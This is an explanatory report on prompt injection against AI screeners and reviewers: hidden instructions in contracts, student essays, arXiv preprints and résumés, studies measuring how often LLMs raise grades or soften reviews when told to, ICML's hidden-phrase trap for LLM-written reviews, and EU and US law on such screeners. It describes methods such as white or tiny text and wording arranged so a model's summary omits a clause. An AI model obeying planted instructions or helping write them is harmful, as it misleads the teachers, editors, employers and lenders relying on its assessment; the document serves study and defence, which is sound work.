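
Robert Nogacki, a Polish lawyer, proposed the term "contractual steganography" in December 2025 for visible, legally correct wording that distorts an AI review without making a human reader suspicious. He develops the idea in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an article on the website of his firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. He suggests that a drafter could cite irrelevant legal authorities, describe a one-sided term as balanced, use phrases that steer interpretation, or make a favourable clause longer and more prominent.

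Nogacki acknowledges that nobody has tested this in contracts, and his evidence comes from related tasks. In a study by Chen and colleagues, LLMs compared two answers after the researchers added a fake reference to the weaker one. When the answers were close in quality, the reference reversed GPT-4's preference in 40% of cases. When one was clearly better, it did so in only 4% to 9%. Nogacki concludes that such wording could change the assessment of a borderline clause but would not make a grossly unfair one look fair. In the résumé experiment by Baxi and colleagues, a sentence of praise likewise helped most among equal candidates.

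Another study he cites, by Malhotra and Dawar, used 100 decisions of India's Supreme Court. A legally irrelevant reference to authority changed one model's verdict in 37% of cases. This study is closer to contract review, but deciding who wins a case is a different task from listing the risks in a lease.

In the later article, Nogacki also withdraws parts of his original argument. He no longer claims that law firms using Gemini would get more optimistic reviews than those using Claude, because the study he relied on tested resistance to harmful requests. He also admits that he overstated the mathematics when he wrote that each reassuring phrase necessarily reduces a model's attention to risks. These corrections make the article more credible, but its central claim is still a hypothesis.

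Nogacki, CLAUSE, ContractEval and the account of Pangea's tests do not describe any real contract that someone worded to get past an AI reviewer. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because most contracts are private and a dispute may arise years after signing. Even then, the wording might look like ordinary drafting, and the other side might not have kept a record of what its software reported.

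### Where drafting becomes deception

Suppose a company leases ovens to the bakery chain, and the lease allows it to double the rent after a year. The bakery has an LLM summarise the lease and signs based on the summary. The company may have put the increase deep in the maintenance terms, a trick that also works on tired human readers. Or it may have described the increase as normal for the trade, which the bakery could check. Whether a person or an LLM reads it, that claim is ordinary advocacy if true and a visible misstatement if false.

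In the difficult case, every sentence in the lease is true, but the company arranged the text so that the model's summary would omit the increase. Nogacki first argued that existing law could not deal with this, but he changed his mind and now compares the model to an interpreter. Under a principle of American tort law, someone who makes a fraudulent statement to a third person can be liable if they expect it to reach the victim. Under US professional rules, a lawyer's partly true but misleading statement can also be a misrepresentation, although lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side.

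He therefore distinguishes between letting the other side's tool make its own mistake and writing the text so that the tool must make one. The distinction is sensible, but "must" is a demanding standard, because models differ and the same model may summarise a lease correctly on a second attempt. Intent to make the bakery believe something false would be a more practical test, and the interpreter comparison already depends on it.

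Intent is much harder to prove here than in the hidden court text cases, where the white type was itself evidence. The company's drafts might help prove it if they showed that the company had repeatedly rearranged the lease until a model missed the rent increase. But testing a draft on a model is not suspicious in itself. An honest company might do it to make sure the model reports the increase correctly, and Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor-relations departments already test drafts on software.

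The reader can protect itself without proving intent. Nogacki recommends removing the padding from a contract and comparing the model's assessments of the two versions. If they differ greatly, a lawyer knows where to look, but the difference does not prove manipulation, because the removed text may have mattered. He also suggests that both sides agree on a plain version for machine review that contains only definitions, rights, obligations, amounts and deadlines.

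Cloudflare's advice to ask narrow questions applies to contracts too. If the bakery asks for every circumstance in which the rent can rise, instead of asking whether the lease is risky, someone can check the answer against the lease before signing.

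## Student papers and research manuscripts with hidden instructions

Students and researchers, like job applicants, write the documents that others use to judge them. A mark can determine whether a student passes a course, and journals and conferences use peer review, in which specialists assess manuscripts, to decide which research to publish. Some teachers and reviewers now use LLMs for part of this work, sometimes against the rules. Experiments on grading have run far more trials than those on résumés and have mostly used newer models.

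### 40,000 grading trials

The largest test comes from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used 72 student papers in four subjects and 72 much longer research papers. A model gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores near the middle of the scale so that an injection had room to raise them.

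Each model graded every paper in its original form and in six manipulated versions. The manipulated versions contained either a one-sentence order to give full marks or a long paragraph that also claimed authority over all earlier instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The models graded each version ten times.

Across the frontier models, the added text raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly, whether or not it reasoned first. Gemini 3 Pro was more easily influenced, similar to Google's models in the lending tests. On the research papers, the long paragraph raised Gemini's scores by more than a point out of 10 when placed at the beginning or in the middle, but not at the end.

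GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored manipulated papers nearly two points higher on average. With this model, the long paragraph was up to six times as effective as the single sentence.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simple, unprotected grading prompt. When an instruction to award the top score was added to exam essays, their scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16.

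Even a vulnerable model may not obey every time. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024) describes a course with more than 1,000 students in which an LLM marked six assignments. The teachers allowed students to try to trick the LLM, and only 53% said they had not. When the researchers ran one manipulated answer through the marker 20 times, the scores averaged 3.6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 4.8. A spread that wide requires nearly all the scores to be 0 or 10, so the trick earned full marks about seven times in 20.

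### What a simple order leaves untested

Wanjura and colleagues tested plain-text instructions that were not tuned to a particular model, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. They did not test data injection or forged evidence, which in lending proved harder to stop than commands. They also did not test visible rewording. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rephrased abstracts raised AI reviewers' scores although the science had not changed.

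A small average gain can also hide large individual effects. An average gain of a quarter of a point could mean that every paper gained a little, or that one paper in 20 gained five points and the rest gained nothing. The second result would matter much more to a university because it would turn some clear failures into passes.

The models almost never flagged the added text, even when they did not follow its instructions. The frontier models flagged it in 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. A teacher who relies on the model's comments would miss nearly all attempts and would need to check the files separately.

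### Eighteen preprints

The best-known attempts in peer review became public in July 2025. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI in 17 preprints, manuscripts that researchers post online before peer review. All were on arXiv, a repository widely used in computer science and physics. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. They hid the instructions in white or extremely small type.

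Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to emphasise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention, which would make the review look more balanced than pure praise.

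Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traced the trend to a social media post.

Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But his search could find only familiar wording, and it would miss any instruction that an author hid in the version sent to reviewers and deleted before posting the paper publicly.

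There is some evidence that authors have hidden instructions to AI in manuscripts sent for peer review. ArXiv publishes the source files of most papers, which can contain passages that the author has switched off so that they do not appear in the PDF. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined the source files of 2.7 million papers posted up to the end of 2025 and confirmed nine with switched-off instructions to AI, which the authors may have used during peer review. Nine may be an undercount, because the search could not detect instructions that had been deleted completely and did not cover manuscripts that never reached arXiv.

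The consequences for the first group of papers were mild. A KAIST professor called the hidden text in his team's paper inappropriate and told Nikkei Asia that they would withdraw it from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported that some papers would also be removed from preprint sites. ICML found a handful of cases among the papers it had already accepted. According to its *Publication Ethics*, ICML reported the authors to its oversight committee and board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked travel.

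By November 2026, hidden instructions had also turned up in published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Taylor & Francis retracted one for breaching the publisher's editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the paper had appeared in a biomechanics journal and that its authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed inserting the text. The paper's acceptance does not show that an LLM reviewed it, let alone that one obeyed the instruction.

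### "A counter against lazy reviewers"

Some authors defended the practice. A Waseda professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was a check on "lazy reviewers" who used AI even though many conferences banned it. By this reasoning, the instruction could affect only reviewers who were already breaking the rules.

The complaint behind this defense is fair. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who received a review that appeared to be written by an LLM. The reviewer recommended rejection and did not answer follow-up questions, while the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not assign a replacement reviewer.

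But the instructions were poorly suited to catching reviewers who used AI. Lin points out that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd request, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. An order to praise the paper improves its chance of acceptance, and an editor can't distinguish the resulting review from honest enthusiasm. Lin calls hiding such orders a questionable research practice, a milder term than misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied the text without much thought.

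Some authors did set real traps. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts, describes a paper with an instruction designed to reveal whether a reviewer had used an LLM. In 2025, ICML explicitly accepted traps of this kind but classed requests for a favourable review as misconduct. It compared such requests to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. The courts in Brazil and Connecticut reasoned similarly when they punished failed attempts.

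The trap defense is weaker still where a conference permits AI in reviewing. AAAI-26 added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). ICML's *LLM Policy* let some 2026 reviewers give submissions to a privacy-compliant LLM. A hidden order to praise the paper could therefore affect a reviewer who had followed the rules.

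### The organisers' own hidden text

Like some authors, the organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in papers, but they did so to detect LLM use by reviewers, some of whom had agreed to use no LLMs at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that every submitted PDF contained a hidden instruction telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident.

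ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke the no-LLM agreement, and a person checked every one. ICML requires some authors to review other papers if they want their own considered, and it rejected 497 papers because the designated reviewer for each had broken the agreement. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. Résumé detectors cannot be nearly as reliable, because they have to judge text that someone else wrote, while ICML knew exactly which phrases to look for.

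The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap mainly caught reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, and news of the trap spread early in the review period.

These 795 reviews are strong evidence that hidden text can steer LLMs in real use. They do not show that it can change a verdict, because the planted phrases had no bearing on a paper's merit. When ICML tested models shortly before the submission deadline, most followed its instruction more than 80% of the time, whereas the frontier models in the Wharton study mostly ignored orders to award full marks. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can include a harmless phrase and still write an honest review. If so, a model that resists a blatant order may still follow other hidden instructions.

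NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planted its own hidden instructions in papers under review in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, told The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text. He reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who did not ask could have blamed an innocent author. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had expressed "overwhelming support".

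### Rejection of every paper by the same author

Conferences also tightened their rules for authors. Under its 2026 policy, ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, treats a hidden request for praise as attempted collusion. If an LLM then produces a positive review, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September that South Korean guidelines also banned hidden prompts.

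ICML set the harshest penalty. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, an injection in one paper can lead to the rejection of every submission by the same author, even if some of the paper's authors did not know about it. The Brazilian courts, by contrast, refused to fine clients who had no part in their lawyers' hidden text. ICML's rule gives co-authors a strong reason to check the final file, but a student could have several papers rejected because of a line that a colleague added.

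### How far AI reviewers can be swayed

The hidden instructions in preprints attracted attention before anyone had shown that they worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them on GPT-4o with two papers that ICLR had rejected. The model listed weaknesses despite being instructed not to, and gave average ratings of 8.7 and 8. But it also rated the papers very highly without the instruction, so the high ratings are not evidence that the instruction worked.

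Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, with 12 models and 898 papers from three past conferences. They hid one sentence requesting a positive review and looked at the papers each model had originally rated below 8 out of 10. The table gives results for five of the models, and its last three columns cover only those lower-rated papers.

| Model | ICLR 2025 papers first rated below 8 | Rating rose, NeurIPS 2022 | Rating rose, ICLR 2025 | Fewer criticisms, ICLR 2025 |
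|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 13% | 7% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 10% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 96% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 74% | 74% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9% | 78% | 36% | 36% |

Newer models can still be vulnerable to hidden instructions. Gemini 3 Flash came out more than a year after GPT-4o mini, but the hidden sentence raised about three-quarters of its lower ratings. Even without manipulation, it had rated 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8, so it would have been poor at screening papers anyway.

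Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised its rating, but four in ten of its reviews contained fewer criticisms. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model softening its reviews, which could influence an editor who reads the comments as well as the score. But some of this effect may be chance, because the measure counts reviews that lost criticisms without subtracting those that gained them.

### Why tests of agents do not settle the question

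AI developers publish results from their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these tests involve agents that use tools. A typical risk is that an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and then sends private data to a stranger. The tester can check whether the agent sent the data.

When a model marks essays, its failures are harder to see than a forbidden action. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and a hidden passage raises an essay from 5 to 6. The model has used no tool and broken no obvious rule, and 6 is a normal mark. Only repeatedly comparing the essay's marks with and without the passage can reveal the change. A model could therefore do very well in a test of forbidden actions and still give manipulated essays slightly better marks.

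The result also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' test, the same sentence raised 96% of GPT-4o mini's lower ratings for one conference and 26% for another. A university, like a lender, would therefore have to test its own set-up.

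## What the law requires of organisations that screen with AI

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the makers of some LLM screeners to protect the software against documents written to mislead it. Until then, and in most of the United States, the rules that affect these screeners cover other matters, such as explaining decisions, having a person review them and checking the software for discrimination. An operator can comply with nearly all of these rules without testing its screener on a manipulated document.

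### The AI Act's duty to resist manipulated input

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bakery chain buys a résumé screener, the vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Article 15 mainly concerns the provider, which must design high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their life.

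The rule on robustness covers accidental problems, such as a line of white text left over in a résumé template. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it.

The cybersecurity rule requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording comes close to describing a manipulated document, although the article does not name prompt injection.

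The duty covers some kinds of manipulation more clearly than others. An applicant may submit a résumé but has no authority to change how the employer's software works, so a hidden order to recommend the applicant seems to be covered. Hidden false skills probably are too, because they exploit the difference between the page and the extracted text. Dilution is less clearly covered, since a long document is not an attack in itself. A forged certificate in ordinary type is hard to call an exploit of the software, because it would deceive a clerk as easily as a model. No court has had to settle these questions, because the duty does not apply yet.

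Article 15 also sets no pass mark. In Taktile's lending test, 2.3% of attacks still worked on the average model with content tagging, and the article doesn't indicate whether that would be acceptable. Official technical standards should eventually help, because the act presumes that a system complies if it meets them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. A vendor designing a screener today therefore has no official test of resistance to manipulation.

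A vendor cannot satisfy Article 15 by making the software treat every applicant as suspect, because the software must also be accurate. The combined defense that Mu and colleagues tested on résumés, for example, also rejected many honest candidates. The vendor must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires it to describe the robustness and security it has tested. An employer should check whether those accuracy figures were measured only on honest documents.

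Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as FinBox Research's *The risk hiding inside every uploaded document* notes. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

### Which screeners count as high-risk

Annex III of the act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. The table shows how the list applies to the kinds of screening people have tried to manipulate.

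| Use of the screener | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Filtering or ranking job applications | Yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except for systems that detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Helping a judge research or apply the law | Yes |
| Marking students' work | Yes |
| Checking advertisements, emails or code for abuse | No |
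| Reviewing research manuscripts | No |
| Reading commercial contracts or company reports | No |
| Checking a supplier's safety certificates | No |

The entry on courts covers systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf. A European court's equivalent of Galileu would be high-risk, but a defense lawyer's chatbot would not be, even though the hidden line in Parauapebas may have been meant for such a chatbot.

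The fraud exception affects lenders that look for manipulated documents. If a lender uses one system to assess borrowers and another to detect hidden text in their bank statements, the first is high-risk, but the second may qualify for the exception, even though a false alarm could lead the lender to refuse an honest borrower. A lender that uses a single model for both tasks can hardly use the exception to avoid the rules on credit assessment. The entry also covers only natural persons, so a loan to a company falls outside it.

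Insurers have no such exception. The law firm William Fry points out in *High risk AI in financial services* that a system for assessing life or health insurance risks remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. Only a separate system with its own purpose would avoid that classification. Hiring has no fraud exception either.

Some systems on the list are exempt because they do only a narrow task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives examples from hiring. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. A background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk is also high-risk. But a tool that checks an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", with staff following up any problem, is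 exempt.

A hidden-text detector could fall on either side of this line. It resembles the register check if it marks a passage for a recruiter to look at, but the background check if it labels the applicant "high manipulation risk" and that label pushes them down the list.

The Commission also exempts software that only organises CV information into a searchable database. This software can add skills hidden in a CV to an employer's records. Its vendor might therefore have no duty under Article 15, while the vendor of the ranking tool that reads those records would have to deal with the result.

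### A deadline in December 2027, with exceptions

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

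Many screeners will not have to comply even then, because a system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 could still sell the same screener to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

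The recital that explains the exemption does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change. Replacing the model can affect a system's resistance to manipulation more than any other change, because models differ so widely in how well they resist it. Vendors also have a reason not to call a change significant, because doing so would make the full set of duties apply.

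### Human oversight and the GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and disregard or reverse its output. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

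Neither article requires a person to read every document the system rejects. The measures must suit the risk and the context, so the vendor and the employer decide how many documents people read.

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's examples include automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

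An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person pass on the software's answer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a résumé score that a recruiter almost always follows. Article 22 does not mention manipulated input. It gives a rejected person some protection against a screener's mistakes, whatever caused them, but does not address manipulated documents that win approval.

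### Reasons, audits and corrections in the United States

American rules vary by industry and by state. Lenders have the clearest duty to explain their decisions. Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

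The reasons a lender gives for turning down an applicant must also be the real ones. If a lender rejected someone mainly because software found hidden text in a bank statement, it could not give low income as the reason. A lender that is unsure about a document can instead tell the applicant that the application is incomplete and ask for more information. Regulation B does not mention documents written to deceive software.

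Banks also follow supervisory guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another regulator asked banks to test how a model behaves over a range of inputs. The guidance does not specifically mention people who manipulate inputs, but a bank could reasonably include manipulated inputs in its tests. Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI risks, reports that newer guidance, SR 26-2, leaves out generative AI and AI agents. If so, the newer guidance does not cover the technology most open to prompt injection. Guidance is not binding law, and banks still have general duties to run their business safely.

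New York City requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it would not reveal a detector that wrongly rejects the same share of every group. For example, if a tool normally selects 20% of both men and women, and false alarms reduce this to 15% for both, the ratio between the groups is still 1. The audit would show no problem, although a quarter of the candidates who would have been selected were rejected.

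California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and testing for bias can help them defend against a claim. The rules do not require employers to test their systems with manipulated résumés, but they could help some applicants who are wrongly flagged. For example, a detector that treated text meant for screen readers as an attempt to deceive might wrongly flag mainly disabled applicants.

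Two further sets of rules start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, 2026). California's rules fall under its privacy law and apply only to businesses that the law covers. They give people rights to notice and information when software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in important decisions. A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" does not count as human involvement, because the rules require the person to know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

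Colorado's new law replaces its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can also have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". These duties apply after a decision and don't cover how well the software resists manipulation.

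The details could still change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law. The state's detailed rules were still in draft at the end of October, and the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise does not bind future enforcement and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. His objection is fair to businesses, but the delay he wants would leave applicants rejected in the meantime without the new rights.

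Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not cover software that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, provided it does not also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. But a summary of a manipulated document can change the decision by repeating a hidden false qualification or omitting an important fact. Whether the law covers such a summary may depend on whether the state treats its contents as an inference.

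### An applicant flagged because of a template

Suppose Robin, the baker, renews the food-hygiene certificate and applies to the bakery chain again, this time using a free résumé template that still contains a line of white sample text listing kitchen skills. The screener detects the line and reports a high risk of manipulation, and the bakery's software sends a rejection. The hireEZ study showed that real detectors also make such mistakes.

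| | EU now | EU from December 2027, if the system is covered | Colorado from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the mistake? | The bakery must take reasonable steps to keep Robin's data accurate | The bakery must also have trained staff overseeing a system that the vendor designed for oversight | The law relies mainly on Robin asking for a review |
| Who must explain the rejection? | The bakery, if Robin asks | The bakery, if Robin asks, including the software's role | The bakery, within 30 days |
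| Who must correct it? | The bakery | The bakery, and the vendor if the design is at fault | The bakery, if Robin asks |

The bakery has most of the duties in both places, even though the vendor's software made the mistake. That makes sense for Robin, who has no contract with the vendor and may not know its name. But the bakery may be unable to explain the flag unless the vendor shows it which passage caused it, so the bakery should ask for this before buying the software.

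In the EU, Robin's rights are strongest if nobody looked at the file, because the rejection was then fully automated. The bakery should already have told Robin that it makes decisions this way, and if Robin asks, it must provide meaningful information about the logic involved. From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions. These rights depend partly on Robin knowing what to ask, and a short rejection email may give no reason to suspect a false flag.

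In Colorado, the bakery must send its description without being asked. If it writes only that "software assisted in assessing your application", Robin still won't know about the white text. The attorney general's final rules could settle how much detail the description needs.

The right to correct data may also not cover the bakery's actual mistake, which is to infer that Robin put the hidden text in the résumé in order to cheat. A record that the résumé contains hidden text is accurate. In Europe, personal data can include opinions about a person, so Robin could argue that the accusation itself should be corrected. Colorado's right covers "factually incorrect" data, which fits an accusation less well. Robin may do better there by asking for a human review, because a person can recognise the sample text and reverse the rejection.

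In most other American states, the bakery would not have to give Robin a reason. Under New York City's law, the bakery would have had to tell Robin in advance that it uses the software, but not that the software had flagged the résumé. A rejected borrower is better off, since Regulation B applies nationwide.

The simplest remedy in every jurisdiction is to show the applicant the flagged passage and ask about it. This does little to help cheats, because someone who hid a line already knows what it says. The operator does not have to reveal how the detector works or how small the type must be to trigger it.

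### Can human review catch the mistakes?

Mintz tells employers that meaningful human review is the most important safeguard because it addresses both manipulation and bias. The Connecticut case gives this advice some support, since a person found the hidden text without a detector. In *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, Mintz adds that review works only if employees know what to look for, and recommends training them to spot hidden text and check credentials.

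Training does not help reviewers much if they never see the document, because a manipulated model's explanation can make an unqualified applicant look like a sensible choice, as Wirth's experiment showed. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". He adds that people do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they often cannot tell how it reached them.

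The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how well this will work, because the causes of the bias often lie with the deployer. For example, a vendor can display a warning about relying too much on scores, but it cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 applications to finish by Friday.

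Human review can also let an organisation blame a reviewer for an error that the reviewer had no means of finding. *Better together* lists accountability among the main reasons for human oversight, along with reducing errors and bringing empathy into decisions, and concludes that the act only partly puts these aims into practice. Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they can see the original page, the extracted text and any differences between them.

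When the review takes place matters as much as how well it is done. Reviewing only the shortlist can correct undeserved successes but not undeserved rejections. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bakery and a recruiter carefully reads the 20 highest-ranked files. The recruiter may find a candidate who got there with hidden text, which protects the bakery from a bad hire. But the false flag put Robin's file at the bottom of the list, so the recruiter never opens it.

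This is the best argument against letting a screener make the first cut if applicants can manipulate it. The danger is the same in the European Commission's example of the background-check tool, where an employer may exclude candidates labelled high-risk before anyone reads their files. For lenders, FinBox recommends putting the rules for human review in ordinary code, so that a sentence in a document cannot make the model skip the review.

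FinBox also warns against relying on a second model to check the first, because both share the same weakness. That is true in principle, and a second model should not be the only check, but the success of Indeed's two-stage detector suggests that it can help.

An outright ban on first-pass screening by LLMs would also have drawbacks. At three minutes per résumé, reading 10,000 applications would take 500 hours, and tired recruiters make mistakes too. An employer that went back to keyword filters would still have to deal with hidden keywords.

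A narrower rule would take much less staff time. It would let software send a document to a person but not reject anyone because of a manipulation flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 résumés with a base rate of 1%, checking all 193 flagged files at three minutes each would take less than ten hours. The employer could also read a random sample of the rejected files. If the screener had wrongly rejected 5% of them, a sample of 200 would contain about ten mistakes, enough to reveal the problem.

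This rule would miss manipulative documents that get past the detector, but it would deal with the clearest injustice with modest effort. It would also serve the purpose of the human-review rules better than having someone sign a list of scores.

### What the person who submits the document is liable for

The AI Act regulates the organisations that make, sell and use AI systems, not the people who submit documents to those systems. In its examples, the Commission places a tool that tailors a candidate's CV to a vacancy outside the high-risk hiring category, because the candidate controls it rather than the employer. If such a tool inserted hidden text, an applicant who had not asked for it would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

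Anyone who deliberately submits a deceptive document is still liable under older laws, which mostly depend on whether a statement is false. A hidden claim to a diploma Robin never earned is as false as a visible one, so the bakery could reject Robin or, if it found out later, probably dismiss Robin. A hidden instruction to recommend Robin is harder to call a misrepresentation because it states no fact, and a hidden list of skills Robin has is not false. An employer would have a stronger case for rejecting applicants who use these tricks if its application terms prohibited hidden text.

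The same distinction can decide whether a loan applicant has committed a crime. Under one US federal law, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence certain lenders, including federally insured banks. The lender does not have to believe the statement, so a failed attempt can be enough, as it was for the courts that punished hidden text in filings. But in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this law does not cover statements that are misleading but true. A forged risk report would therefore break the law, but a true account padded until the model misses a bankruptcy might not. Prosecutors could still consider other fraud laws.

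The operator's duties still apply when an applicant is dishonest. Under the GDPR or Colorado's law, an applicant who hid text can still ask for an explanation and a human review, and the operator needs those procedures because it cannot know in advance which flags are correct. A weak screener also does not excuse the person who exploited it. A lender that approves a bad loan because of a forged report can pursue the borrower but may still have to answer to its regulator for poor controls.

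An honest applicant who loses a place to a manipulated résumé has the least protection. A bakery might truthfully tell this applicant that they ranked eleventh and that it interviewed ten people. The applicant would not learn from this that one of the ten had hidden an instruction in their résumé, and the bakery might not know it either.
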